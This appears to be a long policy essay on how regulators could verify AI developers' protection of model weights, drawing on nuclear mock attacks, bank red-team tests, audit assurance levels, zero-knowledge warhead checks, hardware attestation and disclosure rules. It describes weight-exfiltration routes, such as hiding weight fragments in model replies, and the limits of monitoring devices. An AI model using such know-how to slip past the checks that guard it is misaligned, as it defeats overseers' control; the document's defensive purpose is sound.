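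A successful attack proves, without any of these assumptions, that at least one way in exists. After the repair, the count of failed attacks should restart from zero, because the earlier ones were made against a system that had a flaw. Regulators will therefore get more from mock attacks by using them to find faults than by treating a clean record as a certificate of security.

### How bank regulators do it

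Banks are a closer comparison for digital systems. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a scheme in which specialists attack a bank's computers using the methods of criminals and states that might target it. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for similar tests. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

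A threat-intelligence firm first studies who would want to attack the bank being tested and how they work. A separate team of testers then uses those findings to attack the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks under the EU rules. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, so the ordinary security staff have to notice the intrusion themselves. The NRC could hardly keep such a test secret from armed guards, because they might shoot the testers.

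These schemes also address GAO's complaint about attacks that end at the fence. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, to let them continue. The report records the help, so readers can tell which defences failed and which the testers were allowed to skip. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan for repairs.

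The bank and its supervisors keep the detailed results confidential, and there is no pass mark. This encourages honesty about faults, as in Groom's argument, but here the regulator supervises the test from the start and sees what went wrong.

A developer could host a test like this without putting its weights at risk. The regulator could have the developer store a dummy file the same size as the weights, under the same protection, and ask the testers to try to get it out of the building. The test would cover the alarms on outgoing data as well as the locks.

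Bank tests have limits that would matter more for AI. The bank normally hires and pays the testers. Testers may not bribe or threaten staff, and they need permission before they attack a supplier. Twelve weeks is also short compared with the several years that RAND assumes the most capable attackers have. A developer that passed would have good evidence that it could withstand criminal gangs, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a determined state.

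### Grading the evidence

Anyone who hears a verdict on a developer's security needs to know how much work went into it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate the evidence behind a verdict, such as the RAND security level (SL) assigned to a company's defences. A finding at AAL-3 that a company only reaches SL2 would be more useful than an SL4 rating at AAL-1.

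| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its normal interface; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company says, including that practice matches the documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more |
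| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, samples of hardware to take apart, and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year |

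If RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems, as the company says, its leaked rating probably falls short even of AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it, and some have. They want the most advanced companies to move to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

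The paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Both depend on tools that nobody has yet proven at the scale of a frontier developer. To rule out a secret training run, for example, auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, using records that the company could not forge. For AAL-4, they would also need to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips. The paper's most optimistic dates are early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, and both assume large investments.

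AAL-1 is of little use for weight security, because an auditor who mostly sends questions to a model will learn very little about who can copy it. AAL-2 should catch basic failures of security controls, but only in the parts that the auditor samples. For example, Anthropic left its filters off for its contractors, and an auditor who sampled only ordinary customers' traffic would have found the filters working. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", meaning a conclusion that is true of one part of the company but not of the whole.

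Some parts of AAL-3 could be achieved sooner for weight security than for AI safety in general, because permission to examine any machine or interview any employee requires a law or a contract but no new technology. Finding a copy of the weights that the company has hidden or lost track of would still be about as hard as finding a secret training run.

#### Keeping the auditor independent

Like Wackenhut, an AI auditor can easily come to depend on the companies whose failures it is supposed to find. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay never to depend on the result, and audits to be kept strictly separate from consulting. The lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company, and the rest of the team should disclose any they hold. People should have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. If a company refuses access without a good reason,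 the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That is hard to achieve with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited six of them for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, but a better solution is for someone other than the audited developer to pay. They require this at AAL-3, and hoped for progress on it by the end of 2026. The companies that signed the White House accord are instead hiring their own auditors.

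#### When a finding expires

A finding should also lapse when the facts behind it change. Under the paper's proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and a material change to any of them would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until the auditor reviewed it again. Financial auditors broadly agree on what counts as material, but AI auditors do not yet. A certificate would be worthless if it stayed valid after important security changes, but the company would never have a valid one if every small software update cancelled it.

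A regulator could start by having a weight-security certificate lapse when the developer moves weights to a new data centre, adds a cloud supplier, creates an account that can bypass the approved interface, or raises the limit on outgoing data. The certificate should lapse after a year even if none of these happens.

Brundage and colleagues class a company's general security as something that changes slowly enough for auditors to examine once or twice a year, and they reserve continuous automated monitoring for faster changes. That division suits a reactor, whose walls don't move. At an AI developer, one engineer can undo an important protection in a minute, so auditors should continuously monitor the settings that guard the weights. But a live feed of those settings would be extremely useful to a thief, and developers will be reluctant to send it outside the company.

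## Methods that give an inspector the answer without the underlying data

A live feed of a developer's security settings would be much less useful to a thief if it carried only the answers to an inspector's questions. Visits can also reveal too much, because a cleared reviewer remembers some of what was in the reading room. Arms control negotiators have always had to plan for this risk, because the inspectors may work for a rival state. The United States might want Russian inspectors to be sure that a container holds a real nuclear warhead, but it does not want them to learn how to build one.

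### Escorts, covers and green lights

The simplest method is managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the host may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. In return, it must try to show them in some other way that nothing it keeps from view breaks the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that in nuclear arms control the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously.

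Managed access would suit the physical parts of an AI inspection. An inspector could pick 20 servers at random, check their locks and seals, and watch an engineer try to copy a dummy file while the other screens stay covered. It works badly for settings, because an inspector can't check a list of accounts that is covered.

An information barrier is a machine that reads the secret data and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why such machines are hard to agree on. The host must be sure that the machine does not leak what it measures, while the inspector needs evidence that the host has not rigged it to show green without measuring anything. The machine usually stays with the host between inspections, so the host has time to tamper with it.

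A simple pass mark also makes it easier for a host to cheat. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that checked little more than whether an object contained plutonium of roughly the right type and above a minimum mass. If the minimum were two kilograms, a host could put exactly two kilograms in the container and keep the rest.

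### A warhead test that never records the secret

Glaser and his co-authors borrowed a better idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

Glaser and colleagues illustrate this kind of method with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob counts nine of the pairs to check that she did this. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If Bob now counts 442 marbles in both, he can be fairly confident that the bags were equal, but he can't tell whether Alice added 30 marbles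 to 412 or 40 to 402.

Their warhead test, published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host shines a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the design. To hide the picture, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with whatever count would bring a genuine warhead up to an agreed total. Here is a made-up example with three detectors and a total of 1,200:

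| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Inspector reads | Added by a fake | Inspector reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| B | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,450 |
| C | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,200 |

A genuine warhead gives a count of about 1,200 at every detector. The inspector knew that number before the test, so she learns nothing about the design from it. Random variation normally moves a count of 1,200 by about 35 either way, so the 1,450 at detector B is a clear sign that something is missing from the fake.

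The host could still cheat by preparing preloads to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a reference warhead that she believes to be real, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and she decides at the last moment which set goes with which warhead. If one set suits the real warhead and the other suits the fake, she has an even chance of mismatching them and exposing the fraud. A cheating host would go undetected through five rounds about 3% of the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

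In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. Their seven detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. They tested one arrangement that matched the reference and four that did not, and found the method could confirm that objects were practically identical and identify significantly different ones.

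They also worked out a harder case, with one reference and nine fakes. The host prepares nine preloads to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference. There is a one in ten chance that the inspector pairs everything as the host hoped. Otherwise, if the test misses a wrong pairing 10% of the time, the host escapes detection in another 9% of cases. The total of 19% might be low enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would lower it.

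Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the idea for Sandia National Laboratories in 2015, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, and found some serious weaknesses. The test proves only that objects are the same, so without a trusted reference, every "warhead" might match an empty container. A failed test also leaks information, because any count other than the agreed total reveals something about the preload. If the neutron beam never switched on, the inspector would see the entire preload and could calculate the picture from it. But they thought the inspector's late choice was valuable with any kind of detector.

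Both weaknesses carry over to AI. A developer can prove that a machine runs exactly the program a regulator approved, but the proof is just as valid if that program has a security hole. And if a check on whether the developer has closed every emergency account returns a red light, a thief who sees the result learns that there is an open account worth looking for.

### Four digital tools

Most of the AI methods depend on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing a single weight in a model's file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the weights.

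In hardware attestation, a chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how this would work for a model. The regulator sends a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with the hash of the weights, and the regulator checks the signature against certificates from Intel and NVIDIA. The fresh number stops the developer from replaying an old answer. This design hashes the weights only once, at startup, so the hash alone would not reveal a later change in memory.

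*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the standard scheme, which separates the machine that supplies the evidence, the party that checks it and the party that relies on the result. A customer could therefore rely on a regulator's check without being able to perform it.

A tamper-evident log includes the hash of each entry in the next one. If someone deletes Tuesday's record of a copied file, the recomputed hashes after it will not match the recorded ones. The developer gives the regulator the latest hash each day, so the developer cannot rebuild the chain undetected. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, the developer can reveal one entry and use about 20 hashes to prove that it belongs to a log of a million entries.

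In confidential computing, which RAND's SL4 calls for, the chip keeps a program and its data in an encrypted area of memory that, in principle, even the machine's owner cannot read. A regulator could supply a program that reads the developer's account list there and releases only "yes" or "no", much like an information barrier. The developer would examine the program beforehand, and attestation would show that nobody had swapped it. The regulator should accept a limit on the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility in a million. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, though to test a model's safety rather than a company's security.

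Cryptographic proofs can establish the result of a calculation without a trusted chip. The developer gives the inspector a hash of its data, so that it can't change the data later without being detected, then proves that a stated calculation on that data gives a stated result. In 2015 Marleau and colleagues warned that even a proof about a single hash could take hours or days of computing. Newer methods are much faster, and answering a question about a few thousand accounts takes little computing compared with proving every step of a frontier model's work.

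| Tool | What it proves | To whom | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded a particular program or set of weights | Anyone who sends a fresh challenge and has the manufacturer's certificates | The manufacturer, the chip's secret key and the approved program |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered or removed an entry since the developer handed over the hash | Whoever holds the hash | That the system recorded every event in the first place |
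| Confidential computing | An agreed program processed the hidden data | The developer and the regulator | The manufacturer, the agreed program, and a chip that does not leak through its timing or power use |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated calculation on fixed, hidden data gave this result | Usually anyone who runs the checking software | The mathematics, and that the hidden data is the real data |

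The last column matters most. Anthropic's contractor setting turned off both its bioweapon filters and the record of them, so a tamper-evident log of the filters would have had no entries and no sign of tampering.

These tools are only partly available. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs models in protected memory and publishes which versions of the model and software it approves. Anthropic has published a design for something similar. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service for its own models, and that Google sells protected machines but does not extend the protection to the interface customers use to reach Gemini. Outsiders can't check whether the developers do more internally.

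### Trying the tools on four claims

Suppose a developer claims that it encrypts its weights whenever it stores them. An inspector could ask for random pieces of the encrypted file, but the developer holds the keys, so it could store the weights unencrypted and encrypt each piece on request. *Hourglass Schemes* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to prevent this. The developer puts the encrypted file through a second, deliberately slow conversion and stores the result. If the conversion takes ten seconds and the inspector allows one, only a developer that did the work in advance can answer in time.

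That proves an encrypted copy exists, but the company could keep an unencrypted one beside it. Van Dijk and colleagues relied on cost to discourage this, since a cloud company that cheated would roughly double its storage bill. That deterrent is weak for AI, because a spare terabyte costs a frontier developer next to nothing. *FileDES* (2024), a storage system in which companies prove that they hold encrypted files, has the customer do the encrypting, but a developer storing its own weights has no customer to do this.

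Better mathematics will not make it possible to prove that weights on an ordinary computer have not been copied, because a perfect copy leaves no evidence behind. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) starts from this fact and presents a way to prove that nobody has stolen usable data, but it requires the data to be in a quantum state on a quantum computer. For weights on normal disks, inspectors have to look for stray copies in backups, test machines and cupboards.

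The tools work best for verifying that only approved code can read the weights. The developer can set its key-storage hardware to release the decryption key only to a chip whose attestation matches an approved list, and the regulator can check the hashes remotely and often. Baker and colleagues suggest that such chip features, or devices that monitor the network, might also show that a model stays contained, with its weights encrypted except inside other protected chips.

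Somebody still has to read the approved code, and read it again after each update. This is manageable for a service that answers customers but much harder in research, where staff may load the weights with code they wrote that morning. Gekker and colleagues observe that confidential computing efforts focus mainly on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that protected chips cannot yet support detailed checks of a customer's work without someone seeing the code or data, though the technology is getting close. The arrangement also covers only the copies that the developer encrypted with that key.

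Verifying that no employee acting alone can copy the weights takes several tools. Attestation can show that the key-storage hardware runs a program that requires two approvals to release the key. The program can include a hash of its account list in the attestation, and the developer can then prove, without naming anyone, that no account on the list can bypass this rule. This check would catch a forgotten maintenance account with that ability. A log would show that each release of the key had two signatures.

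But the claim is about people, and software counts accounts, so one employee who has a colleague's password and security token counts as two. Someone can also steal the weights without requesting a copy. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary replies. Their defence rechecks the replies and looks for variation that normal computing cannot explain. They tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. It covers only this route, so the inspector should still have someone try the others, including the help desk.

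Digital tools cannot support the claim that a team has no spies. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among the ways to verify an AI agreement, but say it is unclear how well any of the three works. Interviews, for example, depend on how well the guilty can lie. Gekker and colleagues want checks on finances and foreign contacts that go well beyond a normal employer's. They point to North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, and to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Even after such vetting, a regulator should certify that one spy would not be enough to steal the model, rather than that there are no spies. That is nearly the same as claiming that no employee can copy the model alone, and it is partly testable.

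### When the developer owns the machines

An obvious objection is that the developer, or its cloud supplier, controls the hardware that produces the evidence. Van Dijk and colleagues rejected trusted chips in 2012 mainly because a cloud company with physical access to its machines could easily get around them. Google designs its own AI chips, so in an inspection of Google, an attestation from one of those chips would depend on a key from Google itself.

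Chips from other companies are not very reassuring either. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protective features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

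How much this matters depends on whom the regulator is worried about. A developer does not want its weights stolen, so its main reason to cheat is to hide carelessness or save money. Forging a chip's signature would be an elaborate way to do either, so attestation should be good evidence when the concern is mere negligence. But a foreign intelligence service that can break the protected chip may be able to take the weights without changing the result the regulator sees. Gekker and colleagues say that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, and that a flaw in any one of dozens of components can expose the weights.

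A partial answer is to take the evidence from separate devices that are simpler than an AI chip and that both sides can examine. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side scan the devices and take apart a random sample to check that nobody has added anything for spying or sabotage. The inspectors would check a random sample of the tamper-evident cases. For analysis, the regulator could supply its own computers and guard them in an inner room, while the developer controls what leaves the outer room.

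Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to do without any processor that both sides must trust. Their proposed device sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashes all the traffic. The developer keeps the traffic, and the regulator receives the hashes as light through a fibre. A passive piece of glass splits that light, giving the developer a copy to check that nothing else is going out. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs by a digital coin flip, so that neither can hide a message in them.

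The regulator later picks hashes at random, and the developer must send the matching traffic to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the regulator. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand. If only one record in a million were misreported, the chance would be about 0.3%. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread cheating but could easily miss a single slow theft, so a regulator would also need alarms on unusual traffic.

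The device is still only a design, although a demonstration model should cost only about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It also depends on someone physically monitoring the building, because it cannot detect a hidden radio or a disk in an employee's bag.

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious solution, a sealed "secure weight module" that would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant case, with no command for copying the weights out. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the developer had no other copy of the weights outside the module.

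## What the public can be told

Once an inspector reaches a conclusion, the regulator must decide how much of it to tell the public, who will never see the evidence. American nuclear regulators have changed their minds about this several times since 2001.

### What the NRC publishes about a plant

The NRC colour-codes each fault its inspectors find. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red are progressively worse. In 2002 anyone could see a plant's security findings on the NRC's website, including a yellow one for Vermont Yankee. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2008) reports that the agency took the site down after the September 2001 attacks, checked whether such entries would help an enemy, and put them back after deciding that they posed no undue risk.

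NRC (2004) announced in September that it would again stop publishing the results of security inspections. Its chairman, Nils Diaz, said the commissioners had deliberated for months over the danger that "those who wish us harm" might misuse the information, but the announcement gave no example of a result that would have helped them. UCS suspected another motive, because full mock attacks were about to resume after a three-year break and the attackers had often won before 2001. Its suspicion is a guess, though the timing does look awkward for the NRC.

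The NRC explained at the time that its commissioners had ordered a yearly summary instead of results for each plant. This is aggregate reporting, which means publishing totals for a group of sites without the findings for each. The NRC's own staff soon complained that the restrictions made it hard to meet the agency's goal of openness.

The agency has since begun to release a little more. It now publishes the cover letter of each inspection report, which states whether the inspectors found faults and confirms that the operator has corrected or compensated for them (NRC, 2006). In 2008 the staff wanted to add the colour of each finding and its general subject, such as access control. Borchardt (2008), in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, set three conditions for releasing anything. The information must not reveal a weakness at one site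 or across the industry, it must not help anyone plan an attack, and the operator must already have dealt with the fault.

The system that followed was coarser. NRC (2012) put security findings back on the public website in two colours, green for faults of very low significance and blue for everything worse. The NRC now calls the second group "greater than green". Someone who lives near a plant can learn that inspectors came, whether they found a fault, and whether its significance was more than very low. The NRC also publishes how reliably the plant's intrusion alarms work, but not what the fault was or how the guards performed in the mock attack.

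Safety faults are much less secret. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* names the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey and says water got into the lubricating oil of an emergency generator.

### What the totals show

In 2025 the NRC made 64 findings in 162 security inspections. It rated 57 of them green, the least serious rating. The other seven fell under a separate enforcement scale, and two of those were serious enough for escalated action. Defenders won 30 mock attacks, performed marginally in one and lost two. Even the details in the non-public version are unclassified, since the NRC told Congress that it had no classified items to report for the year.

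A careful reader can learn from totals like these where operators have the most trouble meeting the rules. At power plants it is evidently cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the 61 findings but only 26 of the 285 inspection procedures that the NRC completed there.

The trend is harder to interpret. Findings fell by 48% from the year before, which implies about 123 in 2024, while inspections fell by only 10%. Plants may have improved, and the NRC attributes part of the drop to fewer faults in several areas. But in June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items that each procedure requires. Checking fewer items usually produces fewer findings, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

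The NRC now records more findings per inspection of power plants than it did in 2006, when it made 298 inspections and recorded 73 findings. This comparison does not help much, because the NRC has added regular cybersecurity inspections since 2022, and these produce most of the findings.

The public can see very little about how severe a security failure was. The NRC gives a green rating even when the defenders lose a mock attack, so a year with no finding worse than green can still include a loss that would have been disastrous in a real attack.

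The public figures also don't show whether the same site has failed repeatedly, which would be a scandal in a way that isolated losses would not. From 2018 to 2025, sites lost 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2 mock attacks a year. Eight different sites may each have lost once. But the NRC tests each site every three years, so a single site tested in 2019, 2022 and 2025 could account for five of the eight losses.

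Readers also cannot tell how hard the test was. POGO's *Public Comments on "Security Inspection and Security Performance Assessment of NRC Licensees"* (2008) called the annual report and the cover letters "meaningless to the public", partly for this reason. A POGO staff member had attended more than 50 mock attacks at the government's nuclear weapons sites and seen failures at most of them, but the NRC had reported only five findings from its security inspections for 2007. Either the power plants had much better guards or they faced a much easier attack, and outsiders cannot find out which because the size of the attacking force is secret.

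Totals can also reveal more than the regulator presumably intended. The NRC combines the mock attacks at power plants and the one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium into a single total. But it also states that every lost exercise led to a green finding, and that findings at the uranium factories are not given colours. Both losses in 2025 must therefore have happened at power plants. Revealing that the factory did not lose is harmless. If it had lost, though, similar reasoning could have narrowed the failure to two named places, because there are only two such factories, one in Virginia and one in Tennessee.

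### Why five developers cannot hide in a total

The United States has 95 operating reactors, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, and many of them share a site. Eighteen power plants were due for a mock attack in 2025, though the NRC postponed one to 2026. Mock attacks run on a three-year cycle, so there are about 54 sites, whereas a regulator of frontier AI might have five developers to report on.

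Suppose the regulator announces that exactly one of the developers failed but does not say which. The developers that passed will want to tell their customers. The table shows how likely it is that each developer that stays silent is the one that failed, assuming every announcement is true.

| How many say they passed | Chance for each silent developer, out of 5 | Chance for each silent site, out of 54 |
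|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.9% |
| One | 25% | 1.9% |
| Two | 33% | 1.9% |
| Three | 50% | 2.0% |
| Four | 100% | 2.0% |

Even before any developer discloses its result, insiders can learn a lot from the total. Each developer that passed can rule itself out, so it knows each of its four rivals has a 25% chance of being the one that failed. If none or all five passed, the regulator has published everyone's result.

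Economists call this process unravelling, and it also works with grades. Suppose a regulator privately gives the five developers grades from 1 to 5, one each, with 5 the most secure. Customers who haven't seen the grades assume that each developer has the average, 3, so the two with grades 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The three silent developers now average 2, which gives the one with a 3 a reason to publish. The last two average 1.5, so the one with a 2 publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the remaining developer has a 1, even though it published nothing.

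Unravelling requires that customers know who took the test and can believe the announced results. If the law required the test, customers would know that developers had taken it, and they could believe the announcements because a developer that lied about its result would be contradicting its own regulator.

#### Forbidding developers to announce results

A law could stop developers from publishing their results. American bank examiners already give each bank a confidential rating that the bank generally may not disclose. But there are thousands of banks, and because the others are silent too, the public can't infer anything from one bank's silence.

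With five developers, people would probably learn the results despite the ban. A company that passed could tell customers that it had no plans to change its security this year. It could also offer to compensate them if anyone stole the model, which a company that had just failed would hardly risk. Officials and employees also disclose secrets, as the leaked RAND ratings showed. Banning a company from making truthful statements about itself would also invite a First Amendment challenge, although a developer that had agreed to the ban in a contract would have a weaker case.

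Even if the ban did work, hiding the security results shielded poor performers from financial pressure. UCS told the NRC that Wall Street had been known to lower its projections for power companies whose published safety ratings got worse. An AI developer that spends heavily on security but is not allowed to mention it gets less for its money than one that spends the same on a better model.

Temporary silence is more practical. The regulator could test all five developers, give them time for repairs and publish all the results on a date set in advance. Nobody could announce anything before then. The published results would name each developer and include the original failures. Developers that passed would have less reason to hint that they had, because they would have only a few months to wait.

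#### Whether exposure after repair does harm

Naming a developer that failed and then fixed the fault would hurt its reputation but probably wouldn't help a thief much. An armed group planning to attack a reactor gets one attempt, so it would benefit greatly from knowing which of 54 sites had the weakest guards. Hackers can probe all five developers at once, so they have less need to know which is weakest. The name would still be of some use to a spy agency that must choose where to spend a year recruiting an insider, but the agency would be choosing a company because of a weakness that no longer existed.

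According to POGO, a campaign group, mock attackers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory overwhelmed the guards and reached plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A major news magazine published the story after the laboratory had put temporary protections in place, and the government then ordered improvements across its weapons sites. The example shows that a government can survive the public learning of a terrible test result, but one example from a campaign group does not prove that publicity caused the improvements or that it is always safe.

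POGO wanted the NRC to publish eight facts about a failed exercise once the danger had passed, including why the defenders failed and how the operator fixed the problem. An AI regulator should be more careful with those two facts than with the result, because other companies may still have the same flaw. It can publish the result on the set date and withhold the cause and the fix until those companies have checked their own systems.

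If a developer misses the date, the regulator should publish the failure without its cause. Postponing the result would reward slow work, and the gap in the list would expose the company anyway. Before publishing, the regulator should also require the developer to put a temporary protection in place, such as disconnecting the affected machines, so that Borchardt's third condition still holds.

Companies should not choose how much of their own result to release. In December 2007, after guards were caught sleeping at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the NRC publicly asked operators five questions about keeping guards alert. UCS found that Exelon had made its whole answer public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority had not released even its cover letter. Either Exelon had published information that was dangerous to release, or the Authority was withholding information that was safe.

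### Two reports in Europe

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets different disclosure rules for the regulator and the public. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a full report on its risks and safeguards for the EU AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only if, and to the extent that, the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out anything that would weaken the developer's security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

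This resembles the NRC's two versions for Congress, except that the European developer writes both versions about itself, whereas the NRC reports on others. The AI Office can compare the developer's two versions and object to a misleading summary, but the public has to rely on it to do so.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, is an example of such a summary and also serves as the framework that California requires. OpenAI says it describes how the company assesses the most serious risks and ensures adequate cybersecurity. Readers have to trust OpenAI that the cybersecurity is adequate. The word "adequate" comes from the Code, which asks for "adequate cybersecurity protection" throughout a model's life.

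Neither the Code nor California's law requires the public version to include an outside assessment of the developer's defences. Readers can therefore learn from the summaries which protections a company says it has, as they can from Anthropic's list of ten controls, but may be unable to judge how well those protections work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) compared eight developers with the Code. It listed published frameworks for five of them but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

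*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these decisions. It proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. In a security summary, a developer would have to say which attackers its testers imitated, which parts of the network they did not test and why they stopped. "We tested our defences for two weeks against outsiders" is much less impressive than "we regularly test our defences" because it shows the limits of the testing, and it gives away nothing that a thief could use.

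### What investors must hear

Companies that sell shares to the public have a separate duty to tell the truth about their security. Anthropic took on part of this duty when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The filing had to describe the main risks to the business, which took 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports the company's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

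This kind of list reveals little about how safe the weights are. A company includes a risk so that shareholders cannot later sue it for not disclosing it, and a well-guarded developer has the same reason to do so as a careless one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and thought such documents were mostly repetitive boilerplate.

The duty to report incidents is more specific. Since 2023, a listed American company that suffers a cybersecurity incident has had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it is, the company then has four business days to publish the incident's nature, scope and likely effect. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the Attorney General can delay publication to protect national security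 or public safety.

This could reveal a theft that California's law lets a developer keep secret because nobody was hurt. Anthropic, for example, would have trouble arguing that investors did not care about the loss of its main product. A company like Alphabet, Google's parent, could argue this more easily because it earns most of its money from advertising. The same theft may therefore be material at one developer but not at another, even if it is equally dangerous to the public.

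A developer that fails a mock attack has not had an incident, because nobody broke in without permission. It could keep the failure from investors unless the failure made something it had already told them misleading. So if a regulator made a developer keep its result secret, the developer's lawyers would want it to say as little as possible about security to anyone, which is another reason to keep the period of required secrecy short.

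### Why people believed a claim they could not check

In December 2026 several governments asked the public to accept claims about AI and security without showing the evidence. On 2 December the NSA issued a warning about encryption but did not describe the discoveries behind it. Two days earlier Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards meant to replace today's encryption, so readers could not tell whether the NSA meant that work or something else.

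The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it concerned other algorithms, in current use, and had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

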